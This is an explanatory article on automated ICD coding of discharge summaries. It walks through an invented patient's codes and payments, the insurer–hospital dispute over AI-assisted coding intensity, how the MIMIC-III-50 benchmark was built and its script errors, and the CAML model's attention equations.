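# Automated ICD coding of hospital discharge summaries: the MIMIC-III-50 benchmark and the text evidence behind each code

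## How a hospital stay is turned into ICD codes, and what the codes decide

Automated ICD coding uses software to read the record of a hospital stay and assign codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes so that countries can count illnesses and deaths in the same terms. Clinical coders, who train specifically for this work, have traditionally assigned the codes by hand. They work mainly from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of the stay to describe the diagnoses, the treatment and the course of the illness.

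Researchers usually compare automated systems on MIMIC-III-50, a public test in which a model decides which of the 50 most frequent codes apply to each discharge summary. The summaries come from intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. A hospital that buys such a system needs the words that justify each code as well as the codes themselves, because coders, auditors and insurers all check codes against the record. Following a single stay from the summary to the bill shows why those words matter.

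### The classification and its US versions

An ICD code is a short string that stands for one condition, with characters ordered from general to specific. In the current US version, codes for diseases of the circulatory system begin with I. I50 covers heart failure, I50.2 covers the systolic form, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts too weakly, and I50.23 covers long-standing systolic failure that has suddenly worsened. A code is invalid on a claim if longer codes exist beneath it, so a coder cannot stop at I50.

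Countries adapt the WHO's classification to their own needs. US hospitals used ICD-9-CM, the American version of the ninth revision, until the end of September 2015, and have used ICD-10-CM since. "CM" stands for "clinical modification", and the American versions add detail that the WHO's edition lacks. ICD-9-CM also included a volume of procedure codes, but hospitals now code inpatient procedures in a separate system, ICD-10-PCS. Its edition for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, has 79,256 codes, according to *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*, a notice from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists. The WHO has issued an eleventh revision, but US hospitals still bill in the tenth.

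The hospital stays in MIMIC-III, the database behind the benchmark, date from 2001 to 2012, so they are coded in ICD-9-CM. American hospitals now use ICD-10-CM, which has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes, compared with roughly 14,000 in ICD-9-CM.

### From the record to an ordered list

Federal law requires hospitals in the United States to follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) when they assign diagnosis codes. The guidelines come from two federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). CMS runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Two private bodies, the American Hospital Association and the American Health Information Management Association, approve the guidelines alongside the agencies.

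The coder first reads the whole record, because a progress note may describe more fully a condition that the discharge summary mentions only in passing. The coder then lists the candidate conditions and picks out the principal diagnosis, which is the condition found after investigation to be chiefly responsible for the admission. It may differ from what the doctors suspected when the patient arrived. The coder puts it first on the list, and the later coding steps depend on it.

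Under the guidelines, coders report an additional diagnosis only if it affected the patient's care in at least one way, by requiring clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing and monitoring. Doctors often copy old illnesses and operations from one summary into the next, and the coder leaves out those that have no bearing on the present stay unless hospital policy requires them. A past illness that influenced the treatment can be included, usually as a "history of" code.

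The coder looks up the condition in an alphabetic index and then checks the result in the tabular list, which holds the full codes with notes on what each includes and excludes. Starting from the tabular list is known to cause mistakes. The coder then marks whether each diagnosis was present on admission: Y for yes, N for no, U if the documentation is insufficient, and W if the doctor cannot tell on clinical grounds. If the record is unclear or contradictory, the coder sends the doctor a question, called a query, and waits for an answer. Software then uses the finished list to assign the stay to a payment group, and the hospital sends the claim to the insurer.

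### One patient, coded by hand

Consider an invented patient, a 74-year-old woman on Medicare, whose doctor writes the following summary.

> Admitted with three days of increasing breathlessness and leg swelling. Acute on chronic systolic heart failure, treated with intravenous furosemide. Opacity on the admission chest X-ray raised concern for pneumonia; antibiotics started, then stopped on day 2 when a repeat film was clear. Pneumonia ruled out. Acute kidney injury on day 3, with creatinine rising from 1.0 to 2.1 mg/dL. Furosemide held for two days, creatinine 1.2 at discharge. Type 2 diabetes, controlled by diet, glucose checked daily. Past history of cellulitis of the left leg in 2016, resolved.

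Furosemide is a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail to clear it.

The principal diagnosis is heart failure, which brought her to the hospital and accounted for most of her treatment. The coder looks up "failure" in the index, then follows "heart", "systolic" and "acute on chronic" to 428.23 in ICD-9-CM or I50.23 in ICD-10-CM. The coder doesn't code breathlessness and swelling separately, because they are ordinary symptoms of heart failure.

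The kidney injury qualifies as an additional diagnosis because the doctors monitored it and changed a drug in response. Both versions of the classification call it "acute kidney failure, unspecified", so a coder or program searching the summary for that title would not find it. Because the injury began on day 3, it is marked N, for not present on admission. If the doctor had recorded only the rise in creatinine, the coder could not have assigned the code, because an abnormal laboratory result does not count until the doctor states what it means. The coder could, however, have sent the doctor a query.

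The coder includes diabetes because the staff checked the patient's glucose every day, and she had it before she arrived. The coder leaves out cellulitis, a skin infection that healed ten years ago, because it had no effect on this stay.

The summary mentions pneumonia twice, next to an X-ray finding and a course of antibiotics, but the coder should not assign a code for it because the doctor ruled it out. If the summary had ended with "possible pneumonia" or "pneumonia still to be ruled out", the coder would have had to add the code, because US rules for hospital inpatients treat a diagnosis that is still uncertain at discharge as if it were established.

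| Condition in the summary | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | Present on admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute on chronic systolic heart failure (principal diagnosis) | 428.23 | I50.23 | Yes |
| Acute kidney injury | 584.9 | N17.9 | No |
| Type 2 diabetes without complications | 250.00 | E11.9 | Yes |
| Pneumonia, ruled out | no code (486 would be an error) | no code (J18.9 would be an error) | |
| Cellulitis in 2016, resolved | no code | no code | |

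Even this short, tidy case took some judgement. Real summaries can run to several pages and contain contradictions, and experienced coders make mistakes coding them.

### What the kidney injury code is worth

Medicare pays most hospitals a fixed sum for each stay, whatever the hospital spent on it. The sum depends on the diagnosis-related group (DRG), a payment category that software assigns largely from the ICD codes. There are 768 groups for fiscal year 2027, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's spreadsheet *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*.

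The software starts from the principal diagnosis, which places this patient among diseases of the circulatory system. Since she had no operation, it then puts her in the heart failure family. Medicare has long split that family into three groups according to the most serious additional diagnosis on the claim. Group 291 is for stays with a "major complication or comorbidity", group 292 for those with an ordinary one, and group 293 for those with neither. CMS lists which codes count as major and which as ordinary. Acute kidney failure, N17.9, has long been on the ordinary list and unspecified pneumonia, J18.9, on the major one. Uncomplicated diabetes is on neither.

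Each group carries a relative weight, which expresses how costly its stays are compared with the average Medicare stay, and the basic payment is a multiplication:

payment = weight × (operating rate + capital rate)

HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) lists the rates. A hospital that meets its reporting duties, in an area where wages equal the national average, has an operating rate of $6,848.98 ($4,246.37 for labour and $2,602.61 for everything else). The capital rate, for buildings and equipment, adds $540.03, for a total of $7,389.01.

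CMS recalculates the weights every year. The ones below are round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic, and the official figures differ.

| Diagnosis codes on the claim | Severity group | Illustrative weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I50.23, E11.9 | no complication | 0.60 | $4,433 |
| I50.23, E11.9, N17.9 | complication | 0.90 | $6,650 |
| I50.23, E11.9, N17.9, J18.9 (wrong) | major complication | 1.25 | $9,236 |

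With these weights, the kidney injury code adds $2,217 to the hospital's payment, raising it by half. A code for pneumonia, which the patient did not have, would add another $2,586. Medicare also adjusts payments for local wages, teaching status and the share of low-income patients, then deducts 2 percent under a budget law. These adjustments don't change how a single code affects the total.

The length of her stay hardly affects the payment. A hospital receives extra money for an unusually expensive case only when the costs exceed the payment by more than a threshold, which is $49,346 for 2027. In most groups, the extra money covers 80 percent of the costs above that threshold. The codes determine the payment for nearly all other patients.

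The most serious additional diagnosis sets the group, so a second ordinary complication doesn't change it, and neither does the diabetes. A hospital concerned only with revenue would have little reason to care whether E11.9 was listed, but other users of the codes do care.

### What else the codes feed

Medicare also uses the codes to judge hospitals. *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a notice from the American College of Cardiology, reports that the measures CMS updated for 2027 include deaths after heart attack, heart failure and coronary bypass surgery. The principal diagnosis determines which measure a patient falls under. This patient counts toward the heart failure measure, but she would not if a coder mistakenly made pneumonia the principal diagnosis.

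The additional codes also affect measures of this kind, which compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected among equally ill patients. The estimate of how ill the patients were depends heavily on codes. If coders leave out serious conditions, the patients look healthier than they were, fewer deaths are expected, and the hospital's result looks worse. The admission mark matters too, because Y means that a kidney injury was present when the patient arrived, while the N on this claim means that it developed in the hospital.

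Hospitals gain or lose money based on these scores. According to HFMA, 2,832 hospitals, or 83 percent of those eligible for the penalty, will lose some payment in 2027 for excess readmissions, although the penalty affects only 0.48 percent of Medicare's payments to them. A second programme redistributes about $1.9 billion among 2,448 hospitals according to their performance scores.

Outside the payment system, health agencies count hospital admissions by code, so a false J18.9 adds a case of pneumonia that never happened. Researchers also use codes to decide whom to study. A researcher studying kidney injury during furosemide treatment might pull every heart failure stay coded N17.9. If the coder had left out that code, the study would miss this woman and might include her in the comparison group of patients whose kidneys stayed well. If developers trained a model to predict kidney injury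 and took the codes as the true answers, the same omission would put her record in the training data as a case without the condition, though her creatinine doubled.

These errors are harder to notice than a wrong bill. An insurer has a reason to dispute a payment of $9,236, but perhaps only the patient has a comparable reason to dispute one row in a research dataset. A diagnosis she never had can stay in her records and affect what the next doctor or insurer assumes about her.

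### Under-coding, over-coding and denied claims

Under-coding means leaving out codes that the record supports, such as dropping N17.9 from this claim. Over-coding means assigning codes that the record does not support, such as adding J18.9. The industry calls over-coding that raises the payment upcoding, and deliberate upcoding can lead to a fraud case in the United States. Under-coding costs the hospital money but rarely leads to an investigation.

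An insurer that doubts a code can refuse to pay for the stay, or pay for a cheaper group. This is a claim denial, and the hospital can appeal by showing what in the record supports the code. Shin (2026), a report on an 820-bed hospital in South Korea's newer DRG payment scheme, shows how slow appeals can be. HIRA, the national review agency, applies its own criteria for approving certain diagnoses, and these differ from the guidelines of the Korean version of the ICD. It frequently rejects diagnoses such as acute kidney injury, fluid around the lungs and malnutrition. So a Korean coder can follow the coding rules exactly for a patient like the one above and still have the claim denied.

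Notice of a denial reaches the hospital 9 to 18 months after discharge. A department that misreads a criterion may therefore code every similar patient the same way for months before it learns of the mistake. By then, whoever defends the claim has to work from the written record alone. Shin also reports that after repeated denials, coders become cautious and stop assigning codes they expect the agency to reject. The payer's pressure against over-coding thus leads to under-coding, and real cases of kidney injury are missing from the national data.

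The hospital's answer was to check claims before sending them. Staff wrote HIRA's criteria into a set of 96 decision rules, ran them every night against data from 14 sources, and had a program email the coders a list of doubtful cases each weekday morning. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the system screened 15,388 episodes of care, about two thirds of the hospital's total under the scheme, and flagged 576 items for review. Coders confirmed 50 of these, or 8.7 percent, as errors. The yield varied a good deal by type of item:

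| Type of item flagged | Flagged | Confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Present-on-admission marks | 82 | 20 (24%) |
| Unusually costly stays | 134 | 17 (12.7%) |
| Frequently denied diagnoses | 360 | 13 (3.6%) |

The last row covers the diagnoses that the agency most often rejects. Coders rechecked 360 of these items and found a mistake in only 13. This may mean that most such denials come from disagreement about what should count as kidney injury or malnutrition, and have little to do with careless coding. But the hospital's own coders made these judgments, and the hospital had not yet compared them with HIRA's eventual decisions. The figures also leave out any errors that the rules failed to flag. The checking took only an estimated 1 to 1.5 hours of coders' time a week.

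### The $942 million dispute

In the United States, the argument is now about software. Hospitals have adopted tools that listen to consultations and draft the notes, tools that suggest codes for a coder to confirm, and autonomous tools that assign codes without a coder reviewing the case. *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) describes how insurers also use AI to audit and deny claims.

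In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) attributed about $942 million in extra spending over two years to AI-backed coding, with no matching rise in treatment, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. As in the worked example, hospitals classified more inpatient stays as medically complex, and complex stays cost more. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients should differ. Hashmi allowed that "there may be an element of correct coding there" but thought upcoding through technology was more likely, according to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*.

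BCBSA has a stake in this dispute because it is a federation of the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurance companies, which pay these claims and would pay less if hospitals coded fewer complications. It had made a similar case in March, using an analysis of 2022 to 2025 claims by its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence. It estimated then that more aggressive, AI-enabled coding might account for about $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending.

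Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) reports that most of the increase in the March work came from a tenth of the hospitals, where the share of eligible admissions coded as complex rose from about 47 percent to almost 60 percent by the end of March 2025. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* reports that a single diagnosis, anaemia after acute blood loss, added $22 million to the cost of maternity admissions in one year at the hospitals under study. The link to AI was weaker than the link to coding. In BCBSA's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, the evidence for it is that the shift coincided with vendors' announcements and with hospitals' survey answers about adopting AI tools. This is a reason to suspect AI, but it leaves open how much of the change AI caused.

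Hospitals dispute the $942 million figure, according to WBAP's *Blue Cross Says AI-Enabled Hospital Coding Added $942 Million In Costs* (2026). Their fullest reply to the general charge is *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), a fact sheet published a month before the Blue Cross study by the American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents hospitals. The AHA argues that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing, chronic disease is spreading and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It also says AI helps hospitals meet their legal duty to code correctly. The AHA argues that some insurers use automated rules to cut payments without checking the medical record, and often reverse the cuts on appeal. It adds that several large insurers have themselves faced allegations of inflating diagnoses in government programmes, and cites an estimate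 by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

The AHA's charge against the insurers may be fair, but it isn't evidence about the hospitals' codes. To show that patients are sicker, the AHA cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it treats as a standard measure of how ill patients are. But CMS computes that index by averaging the weights of the DRGs that hospitals bill, according to the file description on its *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page*. If hospitals code more complications, the index rises whether or not patients are sicker.

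BCBSA's main argument, that complexity rose without a rise in treatment, does count against the AHA's explanation, because sicker patients should need more treatment. It is much weaker against the explanation that hospitals used to under-code and better documentation now captures what they missed. Vendors prefer this explanation, and an expert on the hospitals' side put it forward in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). Suppose the doctor in the worked example had written only that creatinine rose to 2.1, and a new tool had prompted her to add "acute kidney injury". The illness and treatment would have been the same, the bill would have gone up by $2,217 on the illustrative weights, and the code would have been right. Claims data can't distinguish that stay from one where the tool prompted a doctor to add a diagnosis the patient did not have. Telling them apart requires checking each code against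 the patient's record.

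## How the MIMIC-III-50 benchmark was built and became the standard

Hospitals can't publish their patients' records, so researchers comparing codes with the text behind them depend on the few collections that are safe to share. Most use MIMIC, a series of databases from one Boston hospital, because the alternatives are much smaller. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) compares MIMIC with other public collections that hold about 1,000 admissions each. MIMIC-III, the third in the series, holds nearly 59,000.

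### The records in MIMIC-III

The Laboratory for Computational Physiology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) assembled MIMIC-III from records that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had collected during routine care. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) list its sources as the intensive-care units' charting systems, the hospital's electronic records and a federal file of deaths. The database covers 49,785 hospital admissions of 38,597 adults between 2001 and 2012, as well as 7,870 newborns admitted up to 2008.

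The adults were very ill, and 11.5 percent of their admissions ended in death. Their median age was 66. The principal diagnosis was a disease of the circulatory system in more than a third of the admissions.

MIMIC-III suits coding research because it contains discharge summaries and the ICD-9-CM codes that the hospital recorded for billing. Researchers therefore had tens of thousands of labeled summaries without paying anyone to label them, although the labels include any mistakes the coders made.

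Before release, the MIT team removed the 18 kinds of identifying detail listed in US health privacy law, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. In free text, such as discharge summaries, software found these details using large dictionaries and pattern matching. The team also moved each patient's dates forward by a single random amount, which placed every stay between 2100 and 2200 and preserved the gaps between events. If the invented heart failure patient were in the database, her cellulitis might date from 2141 and her admission from 2151.

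### Who may use the notes, and with which AI models

MIMIC-III is free, but PhysioNet, the repository that distributes it, gives access only to researchers who complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. Under the agreement, they may use the data only for scientific research, and if they publish results, they must also publish the code that produced them. They may not try to identify patients or share their access with anyone else.

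The ban on sharing also covers AI services. In April 2023, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* told researchers not to send the data to OpenAI's API or paste it into ChatGPT. It suggested Microsoft's Azure version of the OpenAI models, with human review switched off. The current notice, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), names no approved service and strongly recommends models that researchers run on their own machines. Anyone who uses a cloud service must verify that the provider keeps no data, doesn't train on it and lets no employee read it. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because the provider's internal logging or caching can still store the text.

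These rules make it hard to test the strongest commercial models, which run on their makers' servers. A group that tests one on MIMIC-III needs a suitable contract and remains responsible if the provider's assurances prove wrong. Small open models avoid this problem. For example, *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) tests a method for generating codes on Qwen3-0.6B, which can run on a single ordinary graphics card.

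### From raw notes to MIMIC-III-full

The standard version of the data comes from *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), by Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The paper introduced a model with per-label attention, which gives every position in the text a separate weight for each code. To train and test the model, the researchers turned the database into texts paired with their lists of codes.

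Mullenbach and colleagues began with the discharge summaries. Doctors sometimes write an addendum afterwards, so one summary can consist of several notes. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) counts 59,652 discharge summary notes, including addenda. Mullenbach and colleagues joined each addendum to its summary, which left about 52,700 documents, one per admission.

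Next they used the admission number to link the notes to their codes in the billing tables. MIMIC-III stores codes without the decimal point, so their script turned 42823 back into 428.23. They included both diagnosis and procedure codes, about 8,900 different codes in total.

They then divided the documents into three sets. Developers train a model on the training set, choose its settings on the validation set, and report its score on the test set. The documents are split by patient, so nobody appears in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, a model could score well by recognising a returning patient from medical history copied from an earlier document.

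The fourth step was cleaning. The script put everything in lower case and deleted every token (roughly, every word or number) that contained no letters, so "500" disappears and "250mg" stays. It replaced any word found in fewer than three training documents with a placeholder for unknown words. After cleaning, part of the invented patient's summary would read roughly like this:

> acute kidney injury on day with creatinine rising from to mg dl furosemide held for two days creatinine at discharge type diabetes controlled by diet glucose checked daily

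Losing the creatinine values does little harm here, because the doctor also named the condition. Losing the "2" from "type 2 diabetes" matters more, because ICD-9-CM has separate codes for type 1 and type 2, and after cleaning both become "type diabetes" unless the doctor used Roman numerals.

Finally, they cut every document after 2,500 tokens. The median summary has 1,388 tokens, so most are unaffected, but the longest has 7,567. The text removed from a long summary can include the list of discharge diagnoses. Even so, the cut seems to have little effect on performance. Gan and colleagues report that when Edin, Junge and colleagues reran the leading models for *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), cutting at 2,500 words gave almost the same performance as cutting at 4,000.

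The result is MIMIC-III-full, shown here beside the smaller set that Mullenbach and colleagues made from it:

| | MIMIC-III-full | MIMIC-III-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Training summaries | 47,724 | 8,067 |
| Validation summaries | 1,632 | 1,574 |
| Test summaries | 3,372 | 1,730 |
| Different codes | 8,922 | 50 |
| Average codes per training summary | 15.9 | 5.7 |
| Average tokens per training summary | 1,485 | 1,530 |

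Many later papers use the same data but recount the smaller set as 8,066, 1,573 and 1,729, one lower in each case.

### Where the 50 codes came from

Shi, Xie and colleagues introduced the 50-code version in *Towards Automated ICD Coding Using Deep Learning* (2017). They found 6,984 diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III, many assigned to only a few patients, and judged that nobody could train an accurate model on all of them. So they kept only the 50 most frequent codes and listed this among the study's limitations.

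Their model read only the short phrases that doctors list in a discharge summary under headings such as "discharge diagnosis". A program extracted these phrases, and the researchers discarded any stay where it found none. This left 11,523 stays, which they divided into 8,066 for training (70 percent), 1,728 for validation (15 percent) and 1,729 for testing (15 percent).

A year later, Mullenbach and colleagues tested their model mainly on all the codes. They also ran a 50-code test to compare it with this earlier work, under the heading "Secondary evaluations". For that test, they kept only the summaries with at least one of the 50 most frequent codes, then cut the training set to the size that Shi and colleagues had used. The size of the standard training set therefore depends on how many diagnosis lists a 2017 program extracted.

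The cut removed most of the usable data. Kim, Sharma and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the set without it for *AnEMIC*, a software package for benchmarking coding models, and had 44,728 training summaries, more than five times as many. They had 3,234 test summaries, compared with 1,730 for Mullenbach and colleagues (2018). Mullenbach and colleagues mention trimming only the training set, but their test set is within one summary of the size Shi and colleagues used, so they probably trimmed the test set too.

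The comparison was loose even though the sizes matched. Mullenbach and colleagues read the full summaries, and 17 of their 50 codes are for procedures, whereas Shi and colleagues used diagnoses alone. The two lists can therefore share at most 33 codes. Some of Shi and colleagues' codes, such as those for healthy newborns, are not in the 2018 list.

### Which codes are in the set

The list reflects an intensive-care unit with many heart patients. These are 12 of the 50, with the number of stays for each from the recount by Kim and colleagues:

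| ICD-9-CM code | Meaning | Stays | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401.9 | High blood pressure, type unspecified | 20,046 | |
| 38.93 | Placing a catheter in a vein (procedure) | 12,866 | |
| 428.0 | Congestive heart failure, unspecified | 12,842 | No, hers is 428.23 |
| 427.31 | Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | 12,589 | |
| 414.01 | Narrowing of the heart's own arteries | 12,178 | |
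| 96.04 | Inserting a breathing tube (procedure) | 9,493 | |
| 584.9 | Acute kidney failure, unspecified | 8,906 | Yes |
| 250.00 | Type 2 diabetes without complications | 8,783 | Yes |
| 272.4 | High blood fats, other or unspecified | 8,503 | |
| 599.0 | Urinary tract infection, site unspecified | 6,442 | |
| 486 | Pneumonia, organism unspecified | 4,732 | No, ruled out |
| 038.9 | Septicaemia, unspecified | 3,580 | |

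The correct MIMIC-III-50 codes for the invented patient would be 584.9 and 250.00. Her principal diagnosis, 428.23, determines her payment family, but the benchmark would drop it because it isn't among the 50 codes. A model would lose marks for predicting the general heart failure code, 428.0, or for adding 486 because the summary mentions pneumonia.

Two of the 50 codes are in the benchmark by mistake. Kim and colleagues traced the problem to the 2018 script, which read some codes as numbers and dropped zeros at the beginning or end. This altered more than 190 codes and pushed 93.90 (a form of breathing support) out of the top 50. The script also counted a code every time it appeared in a stay, and 33.24 (a lung biopsy) appears 11 times in one stay. With both errors corrected, 93.90 and V45.82 (a past procedure to widen a heart artery) replace 33.24 and 45.13 (an endoscopy of the small intestine).

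Two codes out of 50 probably make little difference to which model looks best, but most researchers reused the script and so inherited its errors.

### Why other researchers adopted it

Mullenbach and colleagues put their code and data splits on GitHub. The data use agreement bars researchers from sharing the notes with each other, but a split is only a list of admission numbers, so anyone with their own access to MIMIC-III can run the code and obtain the same summaries. Kim and colleagues date the dominance of the two datasets from this release. *preprocess mimic3*, a script written for a later model, counts the codes, keeps the top 50 and likewise reads the admission numbers for each split from files.

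The 2018 group also posted trained models. That would be harder today, because PhysioNet treats any model derived from the data as sensitive and asks researchers to share it only through PhysioNet, under the original agreement (*Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC*, 2024).

Training on the small set also takes less compute. It has about a sixth of the training summaries in MIMIC-III-full, and the model makes 50 decisions about each summary instead of almost 9,000, so researchers can try many settings on it. *ACE-ICD* (2025), which trains models on text with the abbreviations spelled out, tried four values of one setting on MIMIC-III-50 and used the best one for the other datasets, because tuning on the full set would have taken too much compute.

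Each code also has plenty of training examples. The 8,067 training summaries have an average of 5.7 codes each, so the average code appears about 920 times. The average for MIMIC-III-full is 85, and a great many of its codes have only a handful of examples. *ACE-ICD* also tests on 50 codes that occur fewer than ten times each, with only 249 training summaries. *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding* (2021), which uses the name MIMIC-III-50, works with the reduced set because most codes are rare.

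Finally, the benchmark was attractive because it came with published results. Mullenbach and colleagues reported five measures for three simple models, two earlier systems and two versions of their own model. Other researchers could copy those rows and add one for a new model to get a publishable comparison. *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems* (2021) lists a 2020 model called HyperCore with the same split sizes and five measures.

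Copied results are comparable only if everyone used the same data, but Kim and colleagues found that the 50 codes varied between papers. One 2021 model, TransICD, used a third list because its developers had fixed the missing zeros but still counted repeated codes.

### The MIMIC-IV benchmarks

MIMIC-IV, the next database in the series, covers the same hospital from 2008 to 2019. Its clinical notes were not yet available when Kim and colleagues wrote in 2022, so coding benchmarks based on it date from 2023. MIMIC-IV includes stays coded in ICD-10-CM, so researchers can test models on the codes that hospitals use now.

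Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Mimic-IV-ICD*, built one benchmark for each version of the classification. They argued that the field relied too heavily on MIMIC-III, with models tuned to that single dataset. They followed the 2018 recipe, splitting by patient and publishing the admission numbers, but kept all the training data in their 50-code versions:

| | Summaries | Different codes | Training summaries in the 50-code version |
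|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (ICD-9) | 52,726 | 8,922 | 8,066 |
| MIMIC-IV (ICD-9) | 209,359 | about 11,300 | 170,664 |
| MIMIC-IV (ICD-10) | 122,317 | 26,096 | 104,077 |

More data did not solve the problem of rare codes. Half of the ICD-10 codes in their set appear on three summaries or fewer.

Edin and colleagues published their own versions of both databases in the same year. They attributed part of earlier models' weak performance to poorly sampled splits and created new splits, which many later papers have adopted.

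*From Documents to Spans* (2026) argues that the newer MIMIC-IV is not a reliable benchmark because coders based some codes on notes that the database leaves out, so nothing in the available text supports them. It uses MIMIC-IV only for training and tests on smaller sets annotated by experts. The same objection applies to MIMIC-III-50, which also pairs the discharge summary alone with codes that came from the whole record.

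### Who still uses MIMIC-III-50

The benchmark is still used but is no longer central. *ACE-ICD* reported results on it in November 2025, using the 2018 split. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) sets out 50-code versions of both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. By August 2026, *CoLa-ICD* (2026) gave its main results on the full MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV sets and put the 50-code scores in an appendix for comparison with earlier work.

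Some recent studies still use 50 codes but change the data. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) takes its 50-code set from the splits by Edin and colleagues, so its scores can't be compared directly with the older ones. *ShifaMind* (2026) picks 50 frequent ICD-10 codes from MIMIC-IV and replaces three, including two that record where an injury happened, because the summaries rarely contain evidence for them.

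Other papers do not limit themselves to the 50 codes. *Beyond ICD Codes* keeps every code in both databases. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) tests AI systems on 150 MIMIC-IV summaries. Rare, uncommon and common codes each account for a third of the sample, because good results on common codes would otherwise hide failures on the rest.

But in July 2026, eight years after the original release, *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* still trained and tested only on the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes. It cut the text at 2,500 tokens and left the full code set for future work.

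## How a model assigns codes to a discharge summary

A model trained on MIMIC-III-50 takes one discharge summary and makes 50 yes-or-no decisions, one per code. Researchers call this multi-label classification because several codes can be correct for the same summary. The model computes a probability for each code and assigns the code if the probability is above a decision threshold, which developers usually set using the validation summaries. For the invented patient, only 584.9 (acute kidney failure) and 250.00 (type 2 diabetes) should have probabilities above the threshold.

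The model outputs an unordered set of codes. It doesn't choose a principal diagnosis or mark which conditions were present on admission, so a coder would still have to do both before the hospital could send a bill. The model also decides each code separately, so it can assign both "diabetes without complications" and "diabetes with kidney complications" to the same stay.

### Why the task is hard

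The evidence for a code may be two or three words in a 1,500-word summary, and the doctor may not use the classification's wording. *CoLa-ICD* gives the example of a history of tobacco use, which a summary may record as "former smoker" or "quit tobacco".

Coding is much harder with the full code set because many codes have few examples. Of the 8,692 MIMIC-III codes that *CoLa-ICD* groups by frequency, 5,336 occur ten times or fewer and only 283 occur more than 500 times. Its model, among the strongest of its kind, has a micro-F1 of 0.69 on the most frequent group and 0.19 on the rarest. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of assigned codes that are correct, with recall, the share of correct codes that the model assigned. Micro-F1 pools all decisions, so frequent codes affect it most, while macro-F1 averages each code's score. Keeping only the 50 most frequent codes removes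 the shortage of examples, but the length and wording of the summaries still make coding difficult.

### CAML, step by step

Mullenbach and colleagues introduced CAML (convolutional attention for multi-label classification) in 2018. Most later models keep its last steps.

CAML first replaces each word with a vector of 100 numbers. Mullenbach and colleagues computed the starting values of these vectors by running word2vec on the discharge summaries. Word2vec gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The vectors of a summary are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, in the order of the words.

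A single word is weak evidence, since "failure" could refer to the heart or the kidneys. The next step, a convolution, therefore combines each run of ten neighbouring words:

hₙ = g(W[xₙ, xₙ₊₁, …, xₙ₊₉] + c)

The square brackets hold ten word vectors laid end to end, 1,000 numbers in all. W is a table of learned weights whose 50 rows are called filters, and c is a list of 50 learned constants. The nonlinear function g is applied to each result, which lets a filter respond to a combination of words and not only to their sum. hₙ is a vector of 50 numbers that describes the ten words starting at position n.

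CAML then makes a separate vector for each code, a method called per-label attention, because the words that matter for kidney failure don't help identify diabetes. For comparison, Mullenbach and colleagues also built a simpler network that reduces the whole summary to one vector, for instance by keeping the highest value that each filter reaches anywhere in the text, and bases every decision on that vector.

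For the code 584.9, CAML has a learned vector u of 50 numbers. It uses u to score every position in the text, then turns the scores into weights:

sₙ = u · hₙ

αₙ = exp(sₙ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. The expression exp(s) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power s, and Σₘ adds up over all positions in the text. This second formula is the softmax. It makes every weight αₙ positive and makes the weights add up to 1. CAML then takes the weighted sum of the position vectors and converts it into a probability:

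v = Σₙ αₙhₙ

ŷ = σ(β · v + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here v is the version of the summary made for this code, β is a second learned vector of 50 numbers, and b is a learned constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ŷ is the probability that 584.9 applies.

The model repeats the calculation for every other code, using a different u, β and b for each, so each code adds only 101 numbers. CAML learns 6.14 million numbers for the full code set, and about 5.2 million of them are word vectors.

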